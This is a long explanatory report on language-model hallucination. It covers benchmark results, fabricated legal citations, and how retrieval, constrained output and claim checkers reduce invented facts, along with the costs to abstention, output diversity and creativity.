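| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon | 55 and 50 | 22 and 8 | 50% and 15% |

In the first pair, Gemini 3 Pro gave a right or wrong answer to about 96 of every 100 questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 78. If the newer model had skipped the 18 additional questions at random, it would have lost about 11 right answers, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. Either it abstained mostly where it would have been wrong, which requires some usable signal of which facts it has learned, or it also learned enough new facts to make up for the right answers it gave up. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

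Kalai and colleagues compared the same two OpenAI models on SimpleQA in 2025, and the newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only two fewer right ones. OpenAI chose and tested both models itself, so independent evidence is important. On *AA-Omniscience*, an independent test, the newer model also gave fewer wrong answers, but the difference was smaller, at 19 per 100. The instructions may explain part of this, since o4-mini almost never abstained on SimpleQA but gave no answer, or only a partly right one, to about 15% of the *AA-Omniscience* questions, where the prompt encouraged it to admit ignorance.

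In the later SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5-mini got almost six more questions per 100 right when told to guess, though some of those extra answers were probably lucky. Its accuracy without that instruction was similar to the older model's, so comparing only the two models makes the loss of correct answers look smaller.

Google's later models show a small trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and giving right ones. Argon gave about 14 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also five fewer right ones. On the revised questions, Carbon gave ten more right answers than Argon, but also two or three more wrong ones. These results give some support to the trade-off claim, but the size of the trade-off varies a great deal between models, and in the best cases developers cut errors sharply while losing almost no right answers.

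### The same model on different settings

Many commercial models let users choose how long they reason before answering. Comparing one model at different settings holds most other things constant. The March results include two OpenAI models at three settings each. The figures are per 100 questions, and the wrong answers are again calculated.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
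|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 18 | 72 | 88% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 22 | 33 | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 24 | 41 | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 29 | 43 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 38 | 38 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 44 | 45 | 80% |

Some reasoning helped both models. GPT-5 mini gave less than half as many wrong answers with medium reasoning as with minimal, and slightly more right ones. But raising reasoning above medium made both models answer more of the questions they could not get right. GPT-5 mini gained two right answers and eight wrong ones, and GPT-5.2 gained six right and seven wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is also higher on high (11%) than on medium (4%).

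Longer reasoning may produce more candidate answers, some of them right, and make the model less likely to abstain, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this. The pattern varies among other models. GLM-5 had a lower hallucination rate with reasoning (34%) than without it (44%), while Kimi K2.5 had a higher one (65% against 48%). Earlier studies of longer reasoning also found mixed results. A hallucination rate therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, and a user can sometimes lower it by changing the setting instead of the model.

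### Size and general ability

Larger models usually get more questions right. Among models whose size is public, *AA-Omniscience* found a clear link between the number of parameters and accuracy, but not between the number of parameters and the hallucination rate. Both patterns also appear across the different sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 models.

| Gemma 3 model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
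|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 1 | 32 | 32% |
| 1 billion | 4 | 81 | 84% |
| 4 billion | 8 | 91 | 99% |
| 27 billion | 12 | 78 | 90% |

Accuracy rises with each increase in model size, but the smallest model has by far the lowest hallucination rate and the 4-billion-parameter model has the highest. The rates for Meta's Llama 3.1 models are just as irregular, at 42% for 8 billion parameters, 75% for 70 billion and, in the *AA-Omniscience* launch results, 51% for 405 billion.

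Some very small models do well on this measure because they rarely answer. On the revised test, LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8%, the third lowest in the ranking after Carbon and Argon. Artificial Analysis at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B as the lowest of all on the old questions, at 1%. In the March results, every model with fewer than two billion parameters got less than 7% of the questions right. If MiniCPM5-1B did no better, it answered at most about eight questions in 100, which would make it of little use as a source of facts.

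These models show that a model need not be large to recognise what it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply output "I don't know", whereas one that has learned some has to estimate whether its answer is right. But small models are not always cautious, as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma shows. Since models of similar size differ so much, training probably matters more than the number of parameters.

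General ability doesn't reliably predict how often a model invents facts either. In the launch results, MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on other tests but poorly on this one because they guessed so often, while the older Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than several models that beat it on other tests. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked Fable 5.2 first on a combined index of nine tests, yet the model's hallucination rate was many times that of Argon, which ranked well below it.

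That index includes results from *AA-Omniscience*, so it is not a fully separate measure of ability. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate another 5%. Developers who want to rank highly therefore have some reason to train their models to abstain. Many other tests give them no such reason because they count only right answers.

Results also vary by subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital and a law firm could reasonably choose different models based on scores in their own fields rather than the overall average.

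### Invented citations in court

False answers do harm when people act on them without checking. The clearest public record comes from the courts, where lawyers have filed documents citing cases that do not exist. By June 2026, according to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the court fined two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. Voss does not name the tracker, so the exact count is less certain than the problem itself.

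The problem affects consultants as well as lawyers. In October 2025, the Australian branch of the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a government report, after readers found invented academic references and a made-up quotation in it.

The number of court cases cannot show how often models invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. If lawyers used it ten times as often and models invented citations half as often, the count would still grow fivefold. A case is also counted only if the lawyer fails to check the citation and someone else notices that it is false, so the count could change with how careful lawyers are or how suspicious judges are, even if the models stayed the same. The filings may also come from older models, or from tools that search for documents before they answer, so they do not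 measure how well the newest models recall cases from memory.

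## How far documents, search and fixed answers reduce invention

Developers can divide the work of answering so that the model supplies the wording and a search engine, a database or a set of approved texts supplies the facts. A complete division would prevent the model from inventing facts while keeping its writing fluent. In most current systems the division is incomplete, because the model still chooses which of the supplied facts to use and can add others.

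### From question to cited answer

The most common design is retrieval-augmented generation, which *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes in two steps. First, search software picks out a few documents from a collection that seem relevant to the user's question. The system then adds them to the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer, often with citations. In the paper's example, a user asks for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court ruling against school segregation. The search finds the record of the case, and the model can copy the year from it.

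Retrieved text changes the probabilities of the next tokens. If a retrieved record gives the year as 1954, "1954" becomes a very probable answer. But the model still selects tokens in the usual way, so it can write something that the documents do not contain.

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's AI assistant on 10 January. She wants a refund on an unopened kettle that her sister bought her there on 2 December, but she has no receipt. The shop's general returns page offers refunds on unopened goods for 30 days. Its page on Christmas gifts offers store credit, but not cash, until 31 January. Neither page mentions lost receipts. A good answer would offer store credit until 31 January and say it is unclear whether she needs a receipt.

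A model that searches documents can still invent facts at several points. If the shop had never published its gift policy, the search would find nothing relevant, and the model might supply a typical policy from memory. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tests a similar situation with 204 questions, each asking for a figure missing from a long document. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented the figure. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing one 98.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% of the time. Strong models can therefore usually recognise that a document lacks an answer, though not all do so reliably.

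The search may also find the wrong passage. With only the general returns page in its prompt, the model would probably tell the customer that she is nine days too late, and cite a genuine page. Even with the gift page in its prompt, the model might promise cash and cite a page that contradicts the claim. It might also correctly offer store credit but add that a bank statement will do as proof of purchase. Many shops have that rule, but this shop's pages do not mention it.

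*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) sorts the failures of one such system, built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. It attributes the largest group to common knowledge, on which the model's training was already as good as the web pages it retrieved. The next largest group was answers that accepted a false premise in the question. Tangential passages, mismatched figures and misread tables caused fewer failures. Larger models also have trouble using information they have been given. In the artificial worlds of *HalluWorld*, leading models seldom misreport what they have directly observed but still make mistakes when tracking changes over several steps.

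### Legal research tools

Law was an early commercial test of retrieval. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, claimed that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in one of the company's products. Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to that product, a second Thomson Reuters product and one from LexisNexis, a competitor, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement.

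The three tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% of the questions accurately and hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI refused, gave an irrelevant answer or gave no supporting source on more than 60%, and answered fewer than a quarter accurately. Despite its many refusals and incomplete answers, its hallucination rate was close to that of Lexis+ AI.

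The errors show why legal retrieval is difficult. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. Old opinions that use the test still closely match questions about abortion law, so a search for similar wording can easily return them. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, although it had a legal database to search. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's mistaken belief that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage, and added more false details.

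These results are now dated. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in an online journal on legal research, advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions of the products. A later benchmark reuses many of the study's questions but tests general assistants with web search instead of the legal products.

### Checking the citations in longer conversations

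That benchmark, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on computer code. Another model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model is prompted to cite a source for each factual claim.

For the first three subjects, an automatic judge picks out individual claims and searches for the cited sources. It reads their full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether each source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a response cites a real paper on the SimpleQA test but wrongly describes its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. For code, the judge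 looks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and a single one fails the whole response.

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. To limit costs, they used 100 opening questions from each of the first three subjects and judged up to five claims per answer.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without and with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, without and with search |
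|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% and 33.0% | 33.5% and 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% and 29.6% | 75.3% and 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% and 29.2% | 74.0% and 48.8% |
| Code | 25.7% and 29.0% | 32.2% and 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% and 30.2% | 53.8% and 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate of invention for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The gains were largest in research and medicine. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search in law, as did Opus 4.5 in code. In law, GPT-5.2's reasoning setting mattered more than search. Without search, its rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 25.7% at the highest setting.

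Citing a source from memory is much harder than stating a fact, and a true claim counts as a failure if its source does not support it. The high rates without search therefore do not mean that most of what the models wrote was false. Both models have since had several successors, so the table is a better guide to what search can fix than to how often current assistants err.

Search corrected references much more successfully than the claims attached to them. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But the cited source still did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. A reader who checks only that the cited paper exists would miss most of these errors.

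Part of the problem is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open from the links they found. The models could therefore cite a paper after reading little more than its title and a search excerpt. Fan and colleagues expect better tools for reading sources and more computation for checking to reduce this kind of error.

Errors can also carry over within a conversation, because a model's earlier answers become part of its prompt. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. Error rates tended to rise from turn to turn in the subjects that required citations, but to fall in the coding conversations, apparently because users' coding requests became narrower.

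Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions about obscure or made-up things. The models were more likely to abstain when a research paper or artwork was invented than when it was real but little known. Similarly, a partly familiar name could keep Claude 3.5 Haiku from abstaining. A system that searches only when the model seems unsure may therefore fail to look up the little-known facts that need checking.

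### Correct answers with weak support

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, bring retrieval to many more people. *The New York Times* asked the AI start-up Oumi to test them. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in the first round, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and 91% in the second, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

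The questions came from SimpleQA. When Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions from memory, it got 28% wrong. The overviews may use a different version of Gemini 3, but the comparison suggests that search removes most of the errors on short questions with documented answers. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 reached 95.1% on SimpleQA with reasoning and web search. They treat this as close to the highest achievable score, since about 3% of the test's answers may be wrong.

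Accuracy here covers only the answer to the question. An overview usually adds other facts, and Oumi used its own checking model, HallOumi++, to compare every claim with the passages that the overview cited. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives results for the 158 questions on which Oumi could make this comparison in both rounds.

| Result on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
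|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The newer overviews gave more correct answers, but their citations fully supported fewer of them. The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* presents them as shares of the correct answers, which would be about 42% and 60%. Results were similar on a larger set of 1,609 questions, available only for Gemini 3, where 39% of the overviews were correct and fully supported, and the cited passages supported 67% of the individual claims.

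An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi compared the overviews only with the passages their citations linked to, and Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have drawn on other parts of those pages or on sources Google did not show. Oumi also sells tools for building checkers like HallOumi++, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people normally search for, and said it prefers its own SimpleQA-Verified. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three points. That answers the objection about errors but not the one about ordinary searches. The Decoder's estimate that a 9% error rate means millions of wrong answers an hour is open to the same objection, because it assumes that everyday searches fail as often as difficult trivia.

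### Guaranteeing the form

Developers can also block every token that would break a required form, such as a product name followed by a number of days. They describe the form with a grammar (a set of rules for which tokens may come next), and the software scales up the probabilities of the permitted tokens so that they add up to 1.

Restricting a model's output to a fixed grammar can make invention worse. Suppose a shop's software asks how many days a customer has to return a damaged item, and the retrieved pages do not include a limit. The model gives "unknown" a probability of 80%, "14" 5%, "30" 10% and "60" 5%. If the grammar allows only numbers, the last three rise to 25%, 50% and 25%. The software then receives a valid number, most often 30, although the model originally gave 30 a probability of only 10%. Adding "unknown" to the grammar would let the model abstain again.

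A grammar can control content to some extent if it allows only entries from a trusted list. A legal assistant restricted to citing cases in a database cannot cite a nonexistent case. It can still choose the wrong case, or describe the right one incorrectly in the sentence before the citation.

### Guaranteeing the content

An approved-answer system extends this restriction to the whole reply. Staff write and check a set of answers, and the model only chooses which one to display. The model can recognise a question in almost any wording, unlike an older scripted chatbot that looks for keywords.

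The table follows the customer with the kettle through three systems.

| System | A reply it could give | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model answering from memory | "Yes, we refund unopened gifts within 60 days." | It may invent any part of the policy. |
| Model with retrieval | "You can get store credit until 31 January", with a link to the gift page | It may use the wrong page, misstate the right one or add a rule about receipts. |
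| Approved answers | The paragraph on Christmas gifts, exactly as staff wrote it | It may choose the wrong paragraph, or staff may have let the paragraph go out of date. It cannot discuss the receipt unless staff wrote an answer about that. |

The approved-answer system cannot invent a rule, but it can still mislead by showing an approved answer that doesn't fit the question. If it displayed the general returns paragraph, every sentence on the screen would be true, but the customer would wrongly conclude that she had missed the deadline. The system therefore needs a way to show a message that none of its answers fits, or to pass the customer to a member of staff.

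The number of fixed answers needed grows quickly with the number of circumstances they must cover. If a return depended on ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the item was a gift and whether the customer had opened it, staff would need up to 1,024 paragraphs to cover every combination. Templates reduce the work. The model chooses a sentence such as "You can return this item until [date]", and an ordinary program fills in the date from the customer's order. Even with templates, the system could not compare two kettles or help the customer write to her sister, which the other two systems could do.

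### Checking claims after the model writes them

A separate checker inspects the model's draft without restricting what the model writes. It splits the draft into claims, looks for evidence for each and flags those without support. In the kettle example, it could compare the sentence about bank statements with the shop's pages, find no such rule and remove the sentence before the customer received the reply.

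How well this works depends on what the checker can read. An earlier checker, SAFE, reads only the short excerpts that a search engine returns, so it can miss evidence further down the page. The judge in *HalluHard* reads full documents. Fan and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts with those of two graduate students who checked more than 120 claims about research papers. SAFE agreed with the students about whether a source supported a claim 81.8% of the time, and the *HalluHard* judge did so 87.9% of the time. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

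High agreement with the students is weaker evidence that a checker works when most claims are unsupported. When Opus 4.5 answered the research questions without search, the sources did not support 83.9% of its claims. A checker that flagged every claim in such answers would agree with the students about 84% of the time. Oumi's validation of HallOumi++ was also small. On 25 accurate overviews, people found no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

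A checker can miss unsupported claims, and it can also delete supported ones, which loses sound information. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 30 of them unsupported, and the checker removes 80% of the unsupported claims and 10% of the supported ones. It deletes 24 unsupported claims and seven supported ones, so the unsupported share of what remains falls from 30% to about 9%. A stricter setting would remove more claims of both kinds.

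A checker that uses the same documents as the model also misses whatever those documents leave out. If the shop's search had found only the general returns page, the statement that the customer was too late for a refund would match that page exactly. The checker would approve the reply, and the customer would never learn about the store credit.

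## What is given up when invention is reduced

A checker that deletes unsupported claims also deletes some correct ones, and a model that declines to answer more often will decline some questions it would have answered correctly. Reducing invention might also make a model's output less varied, its stories less imaginative or its prose worse. These possible losses have different causes, and researchers have measured some much better than others.

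### Right answers withheld

Suppose a calibrated model is given 100 questions. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on another 30, and 20% on the last 20. If it answers everything, it will get 47.5 + 18 + 4 = 69.5 right and 30.5 wrong on average. If it answers only when its confidence is above 90%, as a nine-point penalty for errors would encourage, it will average 47.5 right and 2.5 wrong.

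| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0 |
| Confidence above 50% | 65.5 | 14.5 | 20 |
| Confidence above 90% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Confidence above 90%, with a better signal | 62.5 | 2.5 | 35 |

As the confidence threshold rises, abstaining loses more right answers for each wrong answer it avoids. Abstaining on the 20 least certain questions removes 16 wrong answers and four right ones. Abstaining on the next 30 removes 12 wrong answers and 18 right ones.

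The last row shows what happens if the model gets better at telling which facts it has learned. Suppose that, of the 30 questions at 60%, it is certain to get 15 right and has a 20% chance on each of the other 15, and that it can now tell the two groups apart. It has learned no new facts and would still get 69.5 right if it answered everything, but under the 90% rule it now loses seven right answers instead of 22. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when a model should abstain, and it had a similar effect in real models.

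Some needless abstention comes from how the question is asked. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models without the "Unknown" option on questions where they had chosen it. They got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which is the score one would expect if they could answer about a third of the questions and guessed on the rest. A user who wants 90% reliability would still have been better off without most of these answers. When asked why they had abstained, the models called the question unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases, so their explanations are a poor guide to which abstentions were needless.

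Models also abstain too little on some subjects while doing well on others. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that models abstained almost perfectly on one set of unanswerable questions and almost never on a medical set, and that larger models did hardly any better. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often answer despite internal signs that a question has no answer, as did the models Nguyen and colleagues studied.

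### Less varied output

Post-training can also make a model give nearly the same reply every time to a request with many good answers. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's answers less varied, both for one prompt and across different prompts. The loss is easy to overlook because each reply may look better than before and the sameness shows only across many of them, as *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern's website, points out.

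In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, drew 50 answers to each request from each model, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave the same one, word for word.

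These scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a subject and format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests.

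Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example by asking 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, though they tried 12 topics, and the answers about time were among the least varied.

### Training for truth or for approval

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this narrowing to the people who rate answers, because people tend to prefer familiar text. If training a model to be truthful caused it instead, lost variety would be part of what is given up to reduce invention. The researchers tested their explanation on 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still found the answer more helpful, on average, when a base model gave it a higher probability. This preference was not for truth, since the answers in each pair were equally correct.

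Zhang and colleagues work out what happens when a model learns from such ratings. Among equally good answers,

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where α is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text and β is how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier version. If α is 0, γ is 1 and nothing changes. Suppose a base model tells two equally funny jokes 60% and 40% of the time. With a γ of 5, the shares become 88% and 12%, just as if someone had lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.2.

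Karouzos and colleagues compared the stages of post-training directly, using versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how much 16 answers to each prompt varied in meaning, across 15 tasks. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Imitating sample answers | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
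|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The RL-Zero versions went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which rewarded results in areas such as mathematics, code and following instructions. They kept nearly all their diversity. The largest loss came when the Think version imitated about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. That stage used neither raters' approval nor a reward for truth, so a narrow choice of examples can reduce diversity by itself.

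The comparison is too favorable to rewards for correctness, because the RL-Zero versions also improved less. They solved 49% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. On the same problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also notes that earlier studies of reasoning found a significant loss of diversity when training rewarded only correct final answers.

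Some of the lost diversity is harmless because it comes from eliminating wrong answers. On one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the loss came from reduced variety among correct programs, and the rest came from having fewer wrong ones. On a test of following instructions, however, 83% came from reduced variety among correct answers.

Further training does not have to narrow a model's output either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more varied than the text they should match, and that training on examples can bring models that are too varied or too uniform closer to the right level. These results suggest that narrowing comes more from raters' tastes and narrow examples than from training for truth. But none of these experiments rewarded a model for abstaining when it lacked a fact and then measured how varied its stories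 were.

### Asking for several answers

Users can recover much of the variety without retraining the model. In Verbalized Sampling, a method Zhang and colleagues propose, the user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. The most likely joke is always the same, but a likely list of five contains different jokes. The table shows average diversity scores, out of 100, across the models they tested.

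| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain from Verbalized Sampling comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for many answers. Verbalized Sampling also slightly lowered a judge model's ratings, from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and from 84.0 to 82.8 for jokes.

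Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, at different stages of its training. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. With ordinary requests, it fell to 20.8% after imitation training and 10.8% after preference tuning, but with Verbalized Sampling it stayed at around 30%. So preference tuning made varied poems unlikely but did not remove the model's ability to write them.

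More varied answers need not mean fewer correct ones. On 300 SimpleQA questions, models got 31% right when asked directly and 33% to 35% when the researchers took the most probable answer from a list of possible answers. The list itself is of little use to someone who wants a single fact, such as a birthday. These percentages also don't distinguish false answers from abstentions.

### Invention as a resource

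Some writers think invention is valuable in itself. In December 2023, Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, called language models "dream machines" and wrote that hallucination is all they do. In his account, a prompt starts the dream, and people call it a hallucination only when it turns out to be false. But he ended the post by distinguishing the model from the assistant built on it. The assistant does have a hallucination problem, he wrote, and developers should fix it.

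In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) offer evidence for the value of invention. They use "confabulation" to mean hallucinations in general. They trained a classifier to score how much a text resembles a story, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three collections of dialogue. In all three, replies labelled as hallucinated scored higher on average than truthful ones (0.620 against 0.518, 0.658 against 0.561, and 0.655 against 0.638).

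People wrote the replies in the first collection, while ChatGPT wrote the false replies in the third, where the gap was smallest. Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent, but the link was so weak that a reply's story score barely helps predict its coherence. The study shows at most that invented replies read a little more like stories, which doesn't establish that a model would tell worse stories if it stopped inventing facts.

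Bown replies in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* that people manage to be creative without getting facts wrong. When Bown asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing, the model added a subtitle from a different paper, which is no use to someone looking for the reference. A story the user asked for is different, because the model does not present it as fact.

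Invention can even help with factual work if readers know which parts are invented. *Critical Confabulation* (2026) proposes using models to suggest, within the limits of the surviving evidence, what might fill the gaps that social and political inequality left in historical archives. To test this, the researchers hid one event in a person's timeline and asked models to reconstruct it.

### Creativity and accuracy in the same model

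Fiction and false statements differ in purpose, but a model might produce them with the same internal parts. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied three methods of reducing hallucination, Chain of Verification, DoLa and retrieval, to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. DoLa subtracts an early layer's predictions from the final layer's to select words. The table shows the approximate change in creativity across models.

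| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3% | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | not tested |

For programs, creativity here means using techniques not found in human solutions, and for stories it means repeating fewer phrases. Scores for meeting the task's requirements hardly changed. Chain of Verification mostly raised creativity, which is evidence against a general rule that less hallucination means less imagination. These figures measure only creativity, so they cannot show how much of it a model loses for each false statement it avoids.

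Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, measured creativity and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced each part's output with its average to find the parts that most affected creativity in story writing. Replacing the output of some of those parts reduced creativity but also made the models more accurate on factual questions, with a larger gain than for almost any of 200 randomly chosen parts. In one case, Llama stopped placing the solar system's largest volcano on Venus and correctly named Mars.

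They also steered the models with a direction computed from the difference between creative and ordinary stories. Accuracy below is the share of trivia questions answered correctly. The surprise score measures how much the meaning shifts between consecutive sentences of a story.

| Steering | First model, accuracy and surprise | Second model, accuracy and surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly away from creativity | 54.2% and 0.039 | 50.0% and 0.058 |
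| Moderately away | 51.1% and 0.047 | 49.5% and 0.072 |
| None | 50.2% and 0.051 | 45.0% and 0.079 |
| Strongly towards creativity | 44.0% and 0.057 | 33.8% and 0.083 |

This is the most direct evidence of a trade-off between imagination and accuracy. Strong steering away from creativity raised accuracy by four or five points and lowered the surprise score by about a quarter. In the second model, though, moderate steering raised accuracy by nearly as much and lowered the surprise score by only 9%.

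Glazer and colleagues also steered the models towards factual accuracy and gave them two other creativity tests, one asking for unusual uses of everyday objects and the other for unrelated words. Scores fell by 11% in one of the four combinations of model and test and by 5% or less in the others.

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is built into how these models represent text. Their experiments show that one setting, applied to everything, affects both storytelling and factual accuracy, but not that a user must accept the same setting for a short story and a trivia question. They also suggest designs that separate creative and factual modes. The surprise score is a crude measure of story quality, since a story that jumps between subjects for no reason would score well. Because the prompt asked for a word or phrase, the trivia test measured how often the models were right,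 not whether they could recognise when they lacked the answer.

### The quality of the writing

Very few studies measure whether a model tuned for truthfulness writes worse or handles fewer subjects. The closest evidence comes from Glazer and colleagues, who measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. On ordinary encyclopedia text, disabling parts of the models linked to creativity raised perplexity from 6.50 to 6.51 in Qwen and from 6.40 to 6.41 in Llama. The models still predicted normal prose almost as well as before, but perplexity doesn't measure how well they write.

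In a comparison by Karouzos and colleagues, a judge model preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the stories had become more alike. Post-training as a whole can therefore make individual stories better but less varied. Because it combined many aims, the result doesn't isolate the effect of training for truth. A study by He and colleagues isolated the effect of training for caution but didn't test the quality of the writing.

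Caution could still make long texts less informative. If the 100 questions in the worked example were claims in a biography, a model that kept only those above 90% confidence would cut the text in half. The remaining sentences could be just as well written, and far fewer of them would be false, but the reader would lose 22 true details.
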